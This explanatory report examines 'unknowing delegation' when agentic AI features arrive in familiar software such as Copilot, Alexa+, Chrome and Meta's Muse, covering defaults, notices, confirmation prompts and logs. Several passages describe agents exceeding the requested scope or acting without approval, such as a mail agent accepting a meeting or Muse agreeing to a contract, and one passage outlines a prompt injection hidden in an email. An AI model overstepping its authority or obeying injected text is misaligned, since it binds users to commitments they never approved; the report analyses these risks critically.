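# AI agents added to familiar software: do users know they are delegating?

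## What does it mean to delegate to software without knowing it?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions for a person, such as sending an email, editing a file, booking a table or paying for a purchase. Some agents are separate products that people choose and install, while others arrive as new functions in software people have used for years, such as word processors, mail programs, browsers, shopping and messaging apps, and the assistants on phones and in homes. An agentic feature is a product function that uses AI to take actions, not only to answer or suggest.

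Many agentic features arrive in software updates, so a person can give software the authority to act without ever deciding to. Delegation is unknowing when the user does not know that the feature is present, that it acts, or how much it is allowed to do. The term "unknowing delegation" is slightly awkward, because giving authority normally requires intending to give it. It describes a practical situation in which software can act in a person's name, through their accounts, and the person is unaware of this. Whether the person has authorised those acts morally or legally is a separate question.

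### From suggesting to acting

For years, most AI in consumer software made suggestions. A map app suggested a route or a mail program suggested the end of a sentence, and the user accepted the suggestion or ignored it. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, described the change now under way as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes". The user states a goal, and the software plans the steps and carries them out.

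*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four UK regulators including the CMA, sets out five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and propose what to do next, but the user has to act on the proposal. An "operator", once authorised, completes a bounded job from start to finish, such as submitting an expense claim. The top two levels are the "collaborator", which can start work without constant prompting, and the "autonomous actor", which manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF still considered these two levels largely theoretical and placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level.

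For the user, the important distinction is between an assistant, which proposes actions, and an operator, which takes them. The user can discard an assistant's poor proposal before anything happens, but an operator's poor action has already happened by the time the user sees it. Yet the same button or text box can invoke either one, and a company can turn an assistant into an operator without changing how the product looks. Microsoft announced a change of this kind for Copilot, its AI assistant, in *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026).

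### The task and the discretion that goes with it

Delegation means giving a person or a system the authority to act on one's behalf. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user who delegates a task also gives the agent "considerable discretion over how it is performed". They regard this as unavoidable, because people give short, loose instructions such as "fix a piece of code". The agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose the actions and decide how to report back. At any of these stages, it can complete the task in a way the user did not intend.

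The CMA adds that an agent may also determine when to act and when to seek confirmation, so the user may not be asked before it acts. According to Mittal and colleagues, the agent can also determine what the user is told afterwards.

A single instruction may also set off many smaller actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report of a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant. The agent may share the user's address with the first restaurant, fail to get a table and move on to another. The first restaurant still has the address, a disclosure the user never considered when asking for a table.

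People who want to hand over a task do not necessarily want to hand over the discretion that goes with it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Someone may be glad to have software write and send an email but still want to decide what it commits them to, and a two-word instruction is too short to express that.

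People have always given loose instructions to secretaries and colleagues, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives several reasons why delegating to software is different. Accountability mechanisms have built up around delegation to people, and people work slowly enough for reviewers to keep up. People also signal the limits of their understanding by hedging, asking, or admitting that they don't know, whereas current AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they write. The paper acknowledges that human delegation has long had its own problems, including insider threats. A more basic difference is that people usually know when they have a secretary, but they may not notice when an agent has been added to software they already use.

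### Three things a user may not know

In a hypothetical case, Tom has used the same mail program for six years, and for the last two it has had an AI box. When he types "answer Dana" into the box, the program drafts a reply, and Tom reads it, changes a word or two and presses send. After an overnight update, the box looks the same, but typing "answer Dana" now makes the program both write and send the reply.

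Suppose Tom missed the notice about the update. He lacks awareness of presence because, as far as he knows, the program contains nothing new. He types the usual words, waits for a draft that never appears, and perhaps writes to Dana himself, so she gets two replies.

Or suppose he saw a banner for a "smarter reply assistant" and took it to mean better drafts. The assistant still sends the reply before he has read it. He knows the feature exists, but he lacks awareness of action, the knowledge that it does things its predecessor only proposed.

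A week later Tom understands this and rather likes it. Dana writes again, proposing a meeting on Thursday at four and copying in two colleagues. Tom types "answer Dana", expecting the program only to send a reply. It also accepts the meeting, which puts an appointment in his calendar and tells three people that he is coming. This time Tom knew about the feature and knew that it acted, but he lacked awareness of scope. An agent's scope of authority is the actions it may take, and the data, accounts and money it may use, without asking again. Tom did not know that this scope included his calendar.

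One can argue either way about whether accepting the meeting was part of answering Dana, who had asked a question that an acceptance answers. Software uses its discretion to settle such ambiguities, which is why scope is the hardest of the three for a user to grasp. A company can state presence and action in a sentence, but scope is a list, sometimes a long one, and its edges depend on how the software interprets a request. A confirmation prompt asks for the user's approval just before an action. A prompt reading "Send this reply?" would have alerted the user to the first two surprises, but not to the calendar change unless it also mentioned the calendar.

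Dana is a third party, which means the agent's action affects her but she is neither its user nor its provider. She assumes the acceptance came from Tom and plans her Thursday around it.

Real products already have the abilities in this example. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, describes how Copilot can take a user from a request to a sent email and accept or decline invitations under standing instructions such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if I am free". Unlike in the example, the user of Microsoft's product reviews the email before it is sent and writes the calendar rules.

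### Default-on and opt-in

A default-on (or opt-out) feature is active unless the user or an administrator turns it off, while an opt-in feature stays inactive until someone turns it on. A product can combine the two by making a feature available by default but requiring the user to opt in before it acts. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) stated that Copilot's calendar feature is on by default for people who have Copilot and permission to use agents, but that Copilot takes calendar actions only after the user selects "Allow Actions". Microsoft also stated that the feature covers only the signed-in user's own calendar and that a history page lists each action with an explanation.

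A default-on setting makes unknowing delegation more likely, but either can occur without the other. A user may read about a default-on feature, understand it and leave it running. Another may opt in to a feature with a cheerful name and have little idea of what it can access.

### Three problems that look similar

A mistake within an agent's authority is different from unknowing delegation. If Tom knowingly has the program send his replies and it writes "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", it has made an error in a task he chose to delegate. Mittal and colleagues made a similar distinction when they searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of delegation. They counted cases in which an agent exceeded the requested scope or took consequential actions without approval, and excluded pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. Their category is still wider than unknowing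 delegation, since many people who post in forums about coding agents know that they are using one.

Conversely, the program may write Dana a flawless reply that Tom would never have let it send. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret". Even if Tom is delighted with the reply, he has still delegated unknowingly, because that depends on what he knew when the program acted, not on how well things turned out.

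Unknowing delegation also differs from hijacking, because it needs no attacker and can happen when the product works as its provider designed it. In a prompt injection attack, as the DRCF explains it, an attacker hides instructions inside content that an AI system processes, and the system may follow them because it cannot reliably tell them from legitimate ones. For example, an email that appears to come from Dana could carry a hidden line that makes Tom's program forward his invoices to a stranger. Jenkins and colleagues likewise separate adversaries who manipulate agents from platform operators and developers who shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives, and they argue that the two call for different safeguards. Unknowing delegation can still make hijacking more harmful, because an agent with broad permissions gives an attacker more to misuse, and a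 user who does not know that the mail program can forward invoices has no reason to restrict it.

Lastly, some software only collects data. A mail program that scans Tom's messages to choose advertisements may well do so without his knowledge, and he may have good grounds to object. But this isn't delegation, because the program sends nothing in his name, spends none of his money and makes no promise to Dana. Actions often disclose data too, as the restaurant booking did, so an agentic feature can give Tom reason to object both to what a company learns about him and to what other people now believe he has said or agreed to.

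### Why familiar software is a special case

Someone who installs a new agent knows that it is an agent, but users of a familiar program formed their understanding of it over years when it could not act. Thomas Erickson, a designer at Apple Computer, described a small version of this problem in his 1990s chapter *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*. A six-year-old girl was in an Apple building when an energy management system switched off the lights out of hours. She asked who had done it. Her father told her that the computer had, and she then asked whether he had done it. In Erickson's reading, her model of the world was that "people initiate actions; computers don't".

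Tom holds an adult version of this model, and it was correct until the update. Such models may change slowly. Pochampally and colleagues cite earlier research in which people formed expectations of multi-purpose AI systems from their first experiences and revised them conservatively from task to task. That research did not examine updates to old products, so it supports the point only by analogy, but six years of habit are probably no easier to change than expectations formed in one session with a new system.

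Companies may also add abilities one at a time, such as drafting emails one year, sending them the next, and managing calendars after that. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people can cede information and autonomy to agents in a way that is "gradual enough to go unnoticed".

Erickson also saw that people have trouble reversing actions they did not start. The "undo" command suits software in which the user starts every action. When the system starts one, the user may not notice until the clues are gone, and may not know where to look. The system's label for an event may also differ from the user's. A person might look for a way to control the lights on the fourth floor, while the energy system lists a power subsystem. Similarly, Tom might search the settings for "replies" when the setting is under "calendar actions".

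A familiar product may already have the access an agent needs. A newly installed agent usually has to request access to a mailbox, an address book or a payment card before it can do much, and each request gives the user a chance to learn what the agent is for. But Tom's mail program obtained his contacts years ago to complete addresses as he typed, and a shopping app stored his card so that he would not have to type the number. When such a product gains an agentic feature, it can use permissions he gave for another purpose, and the requests that might have alerted him may never appear. Vargas presents this access as a convenience because the user does not have to supply the recipients, thread history and meeting outcomes that Copilot pulls in.

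Agents built into familiar software are convenient because they can help people who would never install a separate agent. The DRCF expects that agents may make it easier for people with less confidence or skill to participate online by taking on complex digital tasks. But the same regulators warn that agentic AI built into other systems can be hard to see, which limits the ability of both beginners and users with advanced media skills to make informed decisions. Their paper, based on desk research, workshops and a public call for views, identifies this risk but does not measure how many people it affects.

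### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers encountered a similar problem in the 1990s, when airliners carried automated systems that could change what they were doing without a new command from the crew. Pilots repeatedly asked, "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something, or fails to do something, that the crew did not expect. The action need not be a malfunction. Pochampally and colleagues describe the cockpit cases as correct but unexpected actions, and they see the same structure in their own participants' experience with an AI agent.

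The "mode" in the pilots' question is a state of the machine that determines what a given input does. Tom's update in effect changed the mode, because the same words now produced a different result.

Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise users when three conditions coincide: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as the two main causes, which match the last two conditions. An agentic feature added in an update can easily meet all three conditions.

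In the same research, crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays. The aircraft would fly past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and crews sometimes had little time to recover. Similarly, Tom would probably learn about his meeting from Dana or from a clash in his diary.

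When Woods and Sarter took such cases to designers, they often heard that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. They rejected this way of dividing the blame and treated the incidents as failures of coordination between people and machines.

The comparison has limits. Pilots know that the autopilot is on board and that it flies the aircraft, so they never lack awareness of presence or, in general, of action. They lacked something closest to awareness of scope, along with knowledge of what the system was doing at that moment. Most breakdowns in the cockpit had no serious consequences, largely because expert crews caught them in time. Tom's mail program changed overnight, whereas airlines give pilots transition training when they move to a new type of aircraft, although even the training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough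 time for it.

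## How do features that act get into software people already use?

An overnight update gave a box Tom already used in his mail program the power to send email. Companies may also test an agentic feature with volunteers and then make it the default, or let it use permissions that people granted for something older. An employer or a device maker may switch it on for people who never chose it, or a free upgrade may replace the old product. Rollouts often combine these methods, and Microsoft used most of them for Copilot in about seven months.

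### The same button, with more behind it

Until spring 2026, people opened Copilot in Word from a button in the left margin. On 27 February, Microsoft told administrators in *Copilot entry point changes in Word and handoff to Agent in chat* (2026) that a button in the corner would replace it and that more buttons would appear when someone selected text. All the buttons would lead to "Word Agent", a chat pane that became the main way of using Copilot in Word. The rollout to Word users on Windows, Mac and the web ran from late March to late April, and US government customers were due to follow in October.

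Microsoft's stated aim was to make Copilot clearer and easier to find. Users would have noticed that the button had moved, but they could not have learned from this that Copilot now edits the document. Administrators had nothing to do because their existing settings carried over. An organisation that had allowed Copilot into Word when it mostly answered questions therefore did not have to decide again whether to allow it.

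### From preview to default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

People at first had to look for Copilot's ability to act. On 29 September 2025 Microsoft (2025) previewed Agent Mode in Excel and Word. Given a request such as "run a full analysis on this sales data", Copilot would choose formulas, create sheets, check its results and try again. In Microsoft's test, it scored 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks.

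The preview was open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early access programme. According to Microsoft's *Agent Mode available in Excel Labs add-in (Frontier preview)* (2025), an administrator had to enable Frontier for an organisation, and home subscribers had to turn on a switch. Agent Mode then appeared in Copilot's Tools menu, where the user had to select it. A home user therefore made two choices before Copilot changed any cells.

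Microsoft removed these steps over the winter. In December, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that Agent Mode would be available by default in desktop Excel from mid-January, without any action on their part. A roadmap entry dated 25 February 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026), announced that Copilot's ordinary chat in Word would edit the document directly, without the user first choosing a special mode. Microsoft described the changes as "fully reviewable and reversible" and said that users could turn the new behaviour off.

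According to Aldridge's *Microsoft Copilot Just Changed How You Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, a note from an IT services firm, Copilot began acting by default in those three applications on 22 April 2026, and the change "rolled out automatically" at no extra cost. Microsoft explained that its first models had been too weak to operate the applications, which left Copilot a "passive partner", and that newer models could handle multi-step edits.

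The new default applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which organisations buy as an add-on, and Microsoft 365 Premium, a plan for individuals. Microsoft described the features as "also available" on its Personal and Family plans, but Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features*, a technology news report, described them as on by default for consumer subscriptions generally.

Many office workers did not get the change. A week earlier, Microsoft had withdrawn Copilot from Word, Excel and PowerPoint for people in large organisations who had no paid Copilot licence, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Free Copilot Chat in Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Smaller organisations kept a reduced service. Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft's software, reports that about 3% of Microsoft 365 customers pay extra for Copilot, a figure it credits to Microsoft. Access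 has since widened, at least for Excel. Microsoft's current help page, *What is Copilot in Excel?*, lists business and enterprise plans without the paid add-on among the eligible subscriptions.

### Turning it off

Users who want the old behaviour back can switch the menu in the Copilot pane from "Allow editing", the default, to "Chat only", according to Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes a third setting in Excel, in which Copilot proposes a plan and waits for the user to confirm it before changing anything.

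On the iPhone, people who don't want Copilot to edit their Word documents may have to decline each time they open one. Office Watch tried the feature for *Copilot Can Now Edit Your Word Documents Directly on iPhone* and found that tapping a small cross stopped Copilot from editing. The only way it found to bring editing back was to close and reopen the document.

Removing Copilot entirely is a separate step. Personal and Family subscribers can clear an "Enable Copilot" box in desktop Word, but Copilot is always on by default in Word for the web. Administrators cannot turn off Copilot in Excel separately, because Microsoft treats it as part of Copilot Chat, whose settings apply to it.

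### What has changed since April

Microsoft has made Copilot's edits easier to see. An update that began reaching all eligible users in June lets Copilot turn on Track Changes in Word, so its edits show up word by word. In early November, Microsoft began including links in Copilot's Excel replies to each sheet, table or range it changed. Previously, users had to find those changes themselves.

Since late 2025, Microsoft has also offered separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that people can call up by name. It is retiring them by the end of December 2026, according to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), and ordinary Copilot Chat now creates and edits the files. People can therefore get the same work done without typing "@Word", which let them know they were calling on an agent.

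Microsoft has started the cycle again with newer features. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) reported that Autopilot and Copilot Workspaces, which Microsoft promoted at its Ignite conference in November, require the Frontier programme, an extra licence or both. Agent Mode also began in Frontier.

### What Microsoft's figures measure

With the April announcement, Microsoft published figures for the preceding month.

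| Application | Tries per user per week | Retention of new users | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | +52% | +11% | +21% |
| Excel | +67% | +50% | +65% |
| PowerPoint | +11% | +36% | +25% |

These large increases are some evidence that not many people were dismayed to find Copilot rewriting their documents, since the thumbs-up rate should otherwise have fallen. But Microsoft gave no starting levels, so even after a 65% rise, few people may have approved. Microsoft's models also improved over the previous year, so some of the increase may come from better answers rather than from Copilot's ability to act.

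None of the three measures shows what users knew. Suppose someone asks Copilot how to shorten a paragraph, expecting advice, and Copilot shortens it instead. She undoes the change and asks again, more carefully, so she has made two tries where she would once have made one. If she likes the second result, she may press thumbs up, and if she comes back next week, she counts towards retention. A colleague who fully understood the new default could produce the same data.

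To measure awareness, Microsoft could instead ask people, just before their first request under the new default, whether they expect Copilot to change the file or only to reply. It could also count how often people undo an edit within a few seconds, although they may do so only because the edit was poor.

### Old permissions, new uses

In January 2026 Microsoft began expanding Copilot Chat in Outlook for people without a paid Copilot licence. Until then, it had worked on one email thread at a time. Microsoft (2025) had told administrators in November that the expanded version would draw on the user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings, and that users could ask it to help manage their calendar. Administrators did not have to do anything for this change either. Outlook already held the mail and appointments, so users did not have to connect anything new.

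Chrome's autofill has a similar history. For years it has saved people from retyping their names, addresses and card numbers. In October 2026 Google began letting it fill in much more by using Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and Personal Intelligence, which draws on a person's own data (Li, 2026, *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill*). The label "Suggested by Gemini" is accurate for this feature, because the browser proposes an entry and the person decides whether to use it. But Chrome also has an agent that completes forms by itself, which needs the same kinds of detail.

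Inherited access is a more pressing question in messaging apps, because an assistant built into the phone may be able to read encrypted messages. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but the phone has to display it, and the assistant may be able to read what is displayed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that device-level AI should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. It also complains that developers and manufacturers, including Google and Apple, add AI features without clear guidance on how to control what those features can access.

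### When someone else switches it on

At work, the person who accepts a feature is often not the person who uses it. The separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents reached paying organisations in February 2026. Microsoft turned them on by default wherever an organisation had Copilot and had enabled models from Anthropic, one of the companies that supply Copilot's AI models. An administrator might have enabled those models only to give staff a choice of model, but the agents were turned on too. Employees found the new agents in a menu and had to select one before it did anything.

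A good argument for this route is that a competent administrator can test a feature, restrict it and train people before it spreads, which is more than most home users will do. But Microsoft also releases Copilot features to some users within an organisation before the rest, according to its release notes. Colleagues can therefore temporarily have versions that behave differently, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other.

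At home, a manufacturer or another member of the household may make the decision. TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now free to use on Fire TV devices* reported that Amazon has made Alexa+, the new AI version of its voice assistant, free on devices that run its Fire TV software, including televisions from Hisense and Panasonic. Owners do not need an Amazon Prime subscription. A family that chose a Panasonic television for its picture may now have an Amazon agent in the living room. The person who set up the television may know this, but guests and children have no particular reason to know.

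### An upgrade in place of the old product

By October 2026, Alexa+ was also free for all Prime members on Echo speakers they already owned, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Many people join Prime for its deliveries or films, but their membership now includes an agent on a speaker they may have had for years. Such bundling can also raise legal questions, as in Australia's case over Copilot.

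The agent's abilities have grown during the year. In July Amazon introduced a wallet that lets people pay for bookings by voice. Mehrotra (2026) described this as instant checkout in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*. In October a partnership with a travel company let people book a holiday through an Echo (Wilmot, 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*).

Unlike word processors, voice assistants have always been used to carry out tasks on request. Alexa has long switched on lights and set timers, and Siri, Apple's assistant, has sent messages since 2011. Users know that these assistants act for them, but an upgrade can widen the range of actions without their noticing, for example from switching on lights to making payments.

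Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions in Apple's phones and computers, was opt-in when it launched in October 2024. From January 2025, Apple's software updates turned it on automatically on compatible devices, and people who did not want it had to find the setting to turn it off. At that time most of the functions rewrote text or summarised notifications, so the default gave people more suggestions than actions.

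### Google's paid route

Google has kept its assistant and its agent separate. In July 2026 it began pushing an update that added Gemini to Chrome on Android phones. Hawkins (2026), in *New Gemini Update Gives Users More Reason To Ditch Chrome On Android*, expected the update to displease people who did not like Gemini. By August the assistant was reaching Android users across the United States, whether or not they had asked for it. It could summarise pages and answer questions about them.

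Auto Browse, the part of Chrome that carries out tasks on websites, was only for subscribers to Google's more expensive AI plans, as Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported. It also asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. In India, where it arrived later, it can fill in forms, compare pages and assemble a grocery order, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

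Paying for a plan is a weaker kind of opt-in than it appears, because the company can add an agent to the plan later. On 4 December Google extended Auto Browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Existing subscribers had signed up before the plan included an agent that could use websites for them. They now have access to one, although they still have to give it a task before it does anything.

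### A default that Meta reversed

Companies can undo a default quickly when enough people object. Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant, on 7 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Users could name a public Instagram account and have the generator use its photos. Meta included every public account unless the owner opted out.

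AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) describes how Instagram users posted instructions for opting out and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. In Australia, the independent MP Allegra Spender publicly objected to the automatic enrolment and opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, conceding that it had "missed the mark".

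Muse Image only made pictures when people asked for them, so it was not an agent, but its default is relevant here. Meta enrolled one group of people for the benefit of another, and those it enrolled had little to gain by staying in. With Copilot's default, the person whose document changes is usually the person who asked for help, so they have less reason to protest, and they have no union to protest for them. Meta dropped the feature instead of making it opt-in, perhaps because few people would have volunteered their photographs.

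### The case for defaults

Most people never change the settings in their software, so a useful feature that ships switched off will mainly reach those who read release notes and explore menus. The people who would gain most may miss it, such as someone who has never learned to write a spreadsheet formula and could now ask for one in plain words. Copilot's history gives this argument some support. Agent Mode had been in the Tools menu for months, and requests per user rose by half in Word and two-thirds in Excel once users no longer had to look for it, though better models may explain part of the rise.

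Turning a feature on by default is also easier to defend when its mistakes are easy to reverse. A user who dislikes what Copilot did to a paragraph can undo it or return to an earlier version of the file. Trying the feature this way may teach people more than a description in a settings menu would.

But the same inertia weakens the case. If people leave settings alone, even those who would object to an agentic feature will leave it on, so the company cannot take their silence as approval. The company is also not a neutral judge of what should be on. Office Watch argues that Microsoft gave away Copilot Chat in the hope that users would get hooked and pay for an upgrade. A firm with that motive would have reason to turn the feature on by default whether or not it suited users best.

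Undo has limits, even for edits. Erickson observed that people may not notice a change they did not start. Microsoft warns that everyone with access to a shared workbook can see Copilot's changes as soon as the user saves them. A colleague may then copy a wrong total into a budget, and restoring the workbook later will not correct the budget.

When Copilot draws on a person's emails, files and meetings to edit a shared document, it first shows a preview, and the user has to confirm the changes, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*. This step is meant to keep private material from reaching collaborators by accident, which undoing the edit cannot reverse once they have read it.

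### Actions that cannot be undone

Many of the newer actions cannot be undone. Someone who cancels a holiday does so on the seller's terms and may lose most of the price. An email cannot be taken back once someone has read it. Tom can back out of the meeting his program accepted, but only after others have planned around it. So the argument that users can undo what the software does, which works fairly well for a private document in Word, does not support letting software send, buy or share without asking by default.

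The argument about reach still applies to such actions. Someone who finds booking websites difficult may benefit more from an agent that buys a train ticket than from one that reformats a report. A company can meet much of that need by making the feature available to everyone and having it stop before each step that the user cannot undo, as Google does with confirmation prompts in Auto Browse. Stopping conflicts with the appeal of Amazon's voice checkout, which is that it shortens the time between asking for something and paying for it.

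It is hard to decide which steps should need the user's approval. Paying is an obvious case, and most people would also want to approve an email before it is sent. Even filling in a form can leave the user's address with a company permanently, as the restaurant booking did.

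## What are users told, and when?

A company can tell people about an agentic feature in eight ways. Before the feature arrives, it can announce the feature, describe it in release notes and write to administrators. It can then show the user a welcome screen, ask for permission to use an account, and ask again just before the agent acts. Afterwards it can provide a log, and its terms of service apply throughout. Several of these notices never reach the person whose email or spreadsheet the feature will change.

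### Notices that office workers rarely see

Microsoft announced the April change to Word, Excel and PowerPoint in a blog post. It said Copilot would take multi-step actions directly in people's files and called this the "new default experience". Microsoft also listed work still to come, including easier ways to preview Copilot's changes and to understand what it had changed and why. But the likely readers of such a post are IT staff, journalists and enthusiasts, and someone who opens Word to finish a report has no reason to read it first.

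The release notes for Copilot are more precise. Many entries explain what changed, why, and how to try it, and end with a line on the "personal impact". An employee could learn a lot from them if she found the right entry. But Microsoft marks the page as intended for administrators, and in early November 2026 it ran to about 121,600 words, more than eight hours of reading at 240 words a minute.

Messages to administrators are short and usually come before the change. Microsoft sent them about the new Copilot button in Word, the arrival of Agent Mode in desktop Excel and Copilot's wider access to Outlook. None of these changes required administrators to do anything, so they had little reason to write to staff. Timing such a message would also be hard, because Microsoft releases features to some people in an organisation before others. A message to everyone on the first day would send many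 staff looking for a feature they do not have, but by the time everyone has it, the first to get it will have used it without being told.

An office worker can therefore miss the announcement, the release notes and the message to administrators without being careless. Home subscribers have no administrator to receive a message on their behalf.

Meanwhile, the employer may be learning more about the employee. In November Microsoft added a report on agent use to its administrator tools, broken down by user, agent and each pairing of the two. It covers both Microsoft's agents and those an organisation built itself. An employee could appear in it without thinking of herself as someone who uses agents.

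### Welcome screens and permission requests

For many users, the first notice is whatever appears on the screen. Copilot shows a pane with a menu set to "Allow editing". The label is accurate, but the setting is already on, and the user can type a request without looking at the menu.

People who use Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, have a much clearer idea from the start of what they are using. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a product that "actually does the work". Users can name their agent, choose an avatar and adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Almost everyone who has done this must know that the agent is there. Muse has its own separate app, but people can also use it inside WhatsApp, which many of them have had for years. Meta reported in October that more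 than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

Muse then asks for access to one service at a time. For email, the user decides whether Muse may only read messages or may also send them. This is useful because the request itself separates reading from acting. Shopping is less clear. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that Meta's list of partner shops covers two arrangements. With some partners, the customer can connect an account, which lets Muse retrieve a booking or repeat an order. With others, Muse visits the shop's website. A user who sees a familiar shop on the list therefore learns little about how much of her shopping history Muse can see.

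OpenAI uses a scale of permissions for the outside services, or apps, that people connect to its assistant, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, although not every user sees all of them:

- "Always ask" makes ChatGPT request approval even to read information from the app.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it must ask before making changes.
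- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make some changes without asking.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts. OpenAI warns that this carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard menu for a whole account, though it may appear for a single app.

The "low-risk" level is the hardest to understand, because OpenAI decides what counts as low risk. According to its guide, an action "may" need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, editing a file, changing who can see something and making a purchase. Because these actions only "may" need review, someone who picks this level cannot tell from the guide whether ChatGPT will ask before it edits a particular shared file.

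An employee is even less likely to know the full scope. OpenAI lists six kinds of control that affect what ChatGPT can do with an app in a managed workspace, and the employee's permission level is only one of them. The others include the workspace's settings and the access granted by the company that runs the connected service. OpenAI also cautions that limits on an app's direct actions do not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from data it has already synced.

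### The prompt before an action

A confirmation prompt reaches the right person at the right time. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline or allow the action once.

The same card may offer to allow future low-risk actions on that account. For some personal accounts, it may offer "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT take supported actions without asking again. These options spare people from approving the same harmless step repeatedly. But someone in a hurry to create a single calendar entry can also expand what ChatGPT may do with the whole account, and she will see fewer prompts from then on. If she later tightens the setting, the account stays connected until she disconnects it separately.

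Muse requires separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a way to pay. GeekRadar warns that an order for shoes in the wrong size can have the right price, so a shopper who checks only the total will approve it. A good approval prompt must also show the item, the seller and the delivery date.

### What Meta's promise leaves out

Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase", but does not say in its launch announcement which other actions count as sensitive. TechRepublic wrote, more loosely, that such actions "can require" approval.

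In the same announcement, Meta says Muse can fill in forms, negotiate for the user, and help to sell a car for more money or lower a bill. These tasks need not involve an email or a purchase.

Suppose someone asks Muse to lower her phone bill. Muse bargains with an employee in the chat window on the phone company's website. The employee offers a cheaper rate in exchange for a new two-year contract, and Muse accepts. Muse has sent no email and bought nothing, but the customer is now bound by a contract she may not have wanted. Meta's stated rule does not settle whether Muse should have asked her first.

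Forms raise the same difficulty as the restaurant booking, since Muse might give an insurer the user's medical history just to get a quotation.

Muse may well stop in both cases. A separate system called Sentinel checks what Muse tries to do and can allow the action, block it or ask the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, so an action missing from the promise may still be checked. But the user cannot predict which actions Sentinel will refer to her and which it will approve by itself. She learns about the actions it refers to her when a prompt appears, but she can learn about those it approves by itself only by looking at the log.

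### Records of what the agent did

Meta describes the log as a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Including planned actions is a good idea, because users can then intervene before Muse acts. They can also watch Muse's browser while it works, and take over or stop the task.

Logs work best for people who already know there is something to look up. Muse users mostly know this, but they can lose track because Muse keeps working after they close the app, and a standing request to look for a gift can continue after the conversation ends. In Excel, Copilot links to the cells it changed in its reply, where users are already looking, so they don't need to know that a history page exists.

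A log also comes too late for actions the user cannot reverse. It would have shown Tom that his mail program had accepted the meeting, but only after Dana had received the acceptance.

### Terms of service

Companies normally set out who is responsible for a mistake in their terms of service, which every user agrees to. The guides that explain how an agent works may leave this out. OpenAI's guide to app permissions does not discuss who is responsible for a wrong action. Meta's launch announcement covers one part of the subject. It describes the protections that some purchases get from Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, including cover for lost or damaged goods and free returns on eligible purchases.

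Terms of service can be much blunter than marketing about who is responsible for an agent. Meta owns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its terms make people solely responsible for what their agents do and fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Moltbook is separate from Muse, and its users deliberately send agents there. Still, a similar clause in a mail program's terms would make Tom responsible for a meeting he did not know the program could accept, though a court might not enforce it.

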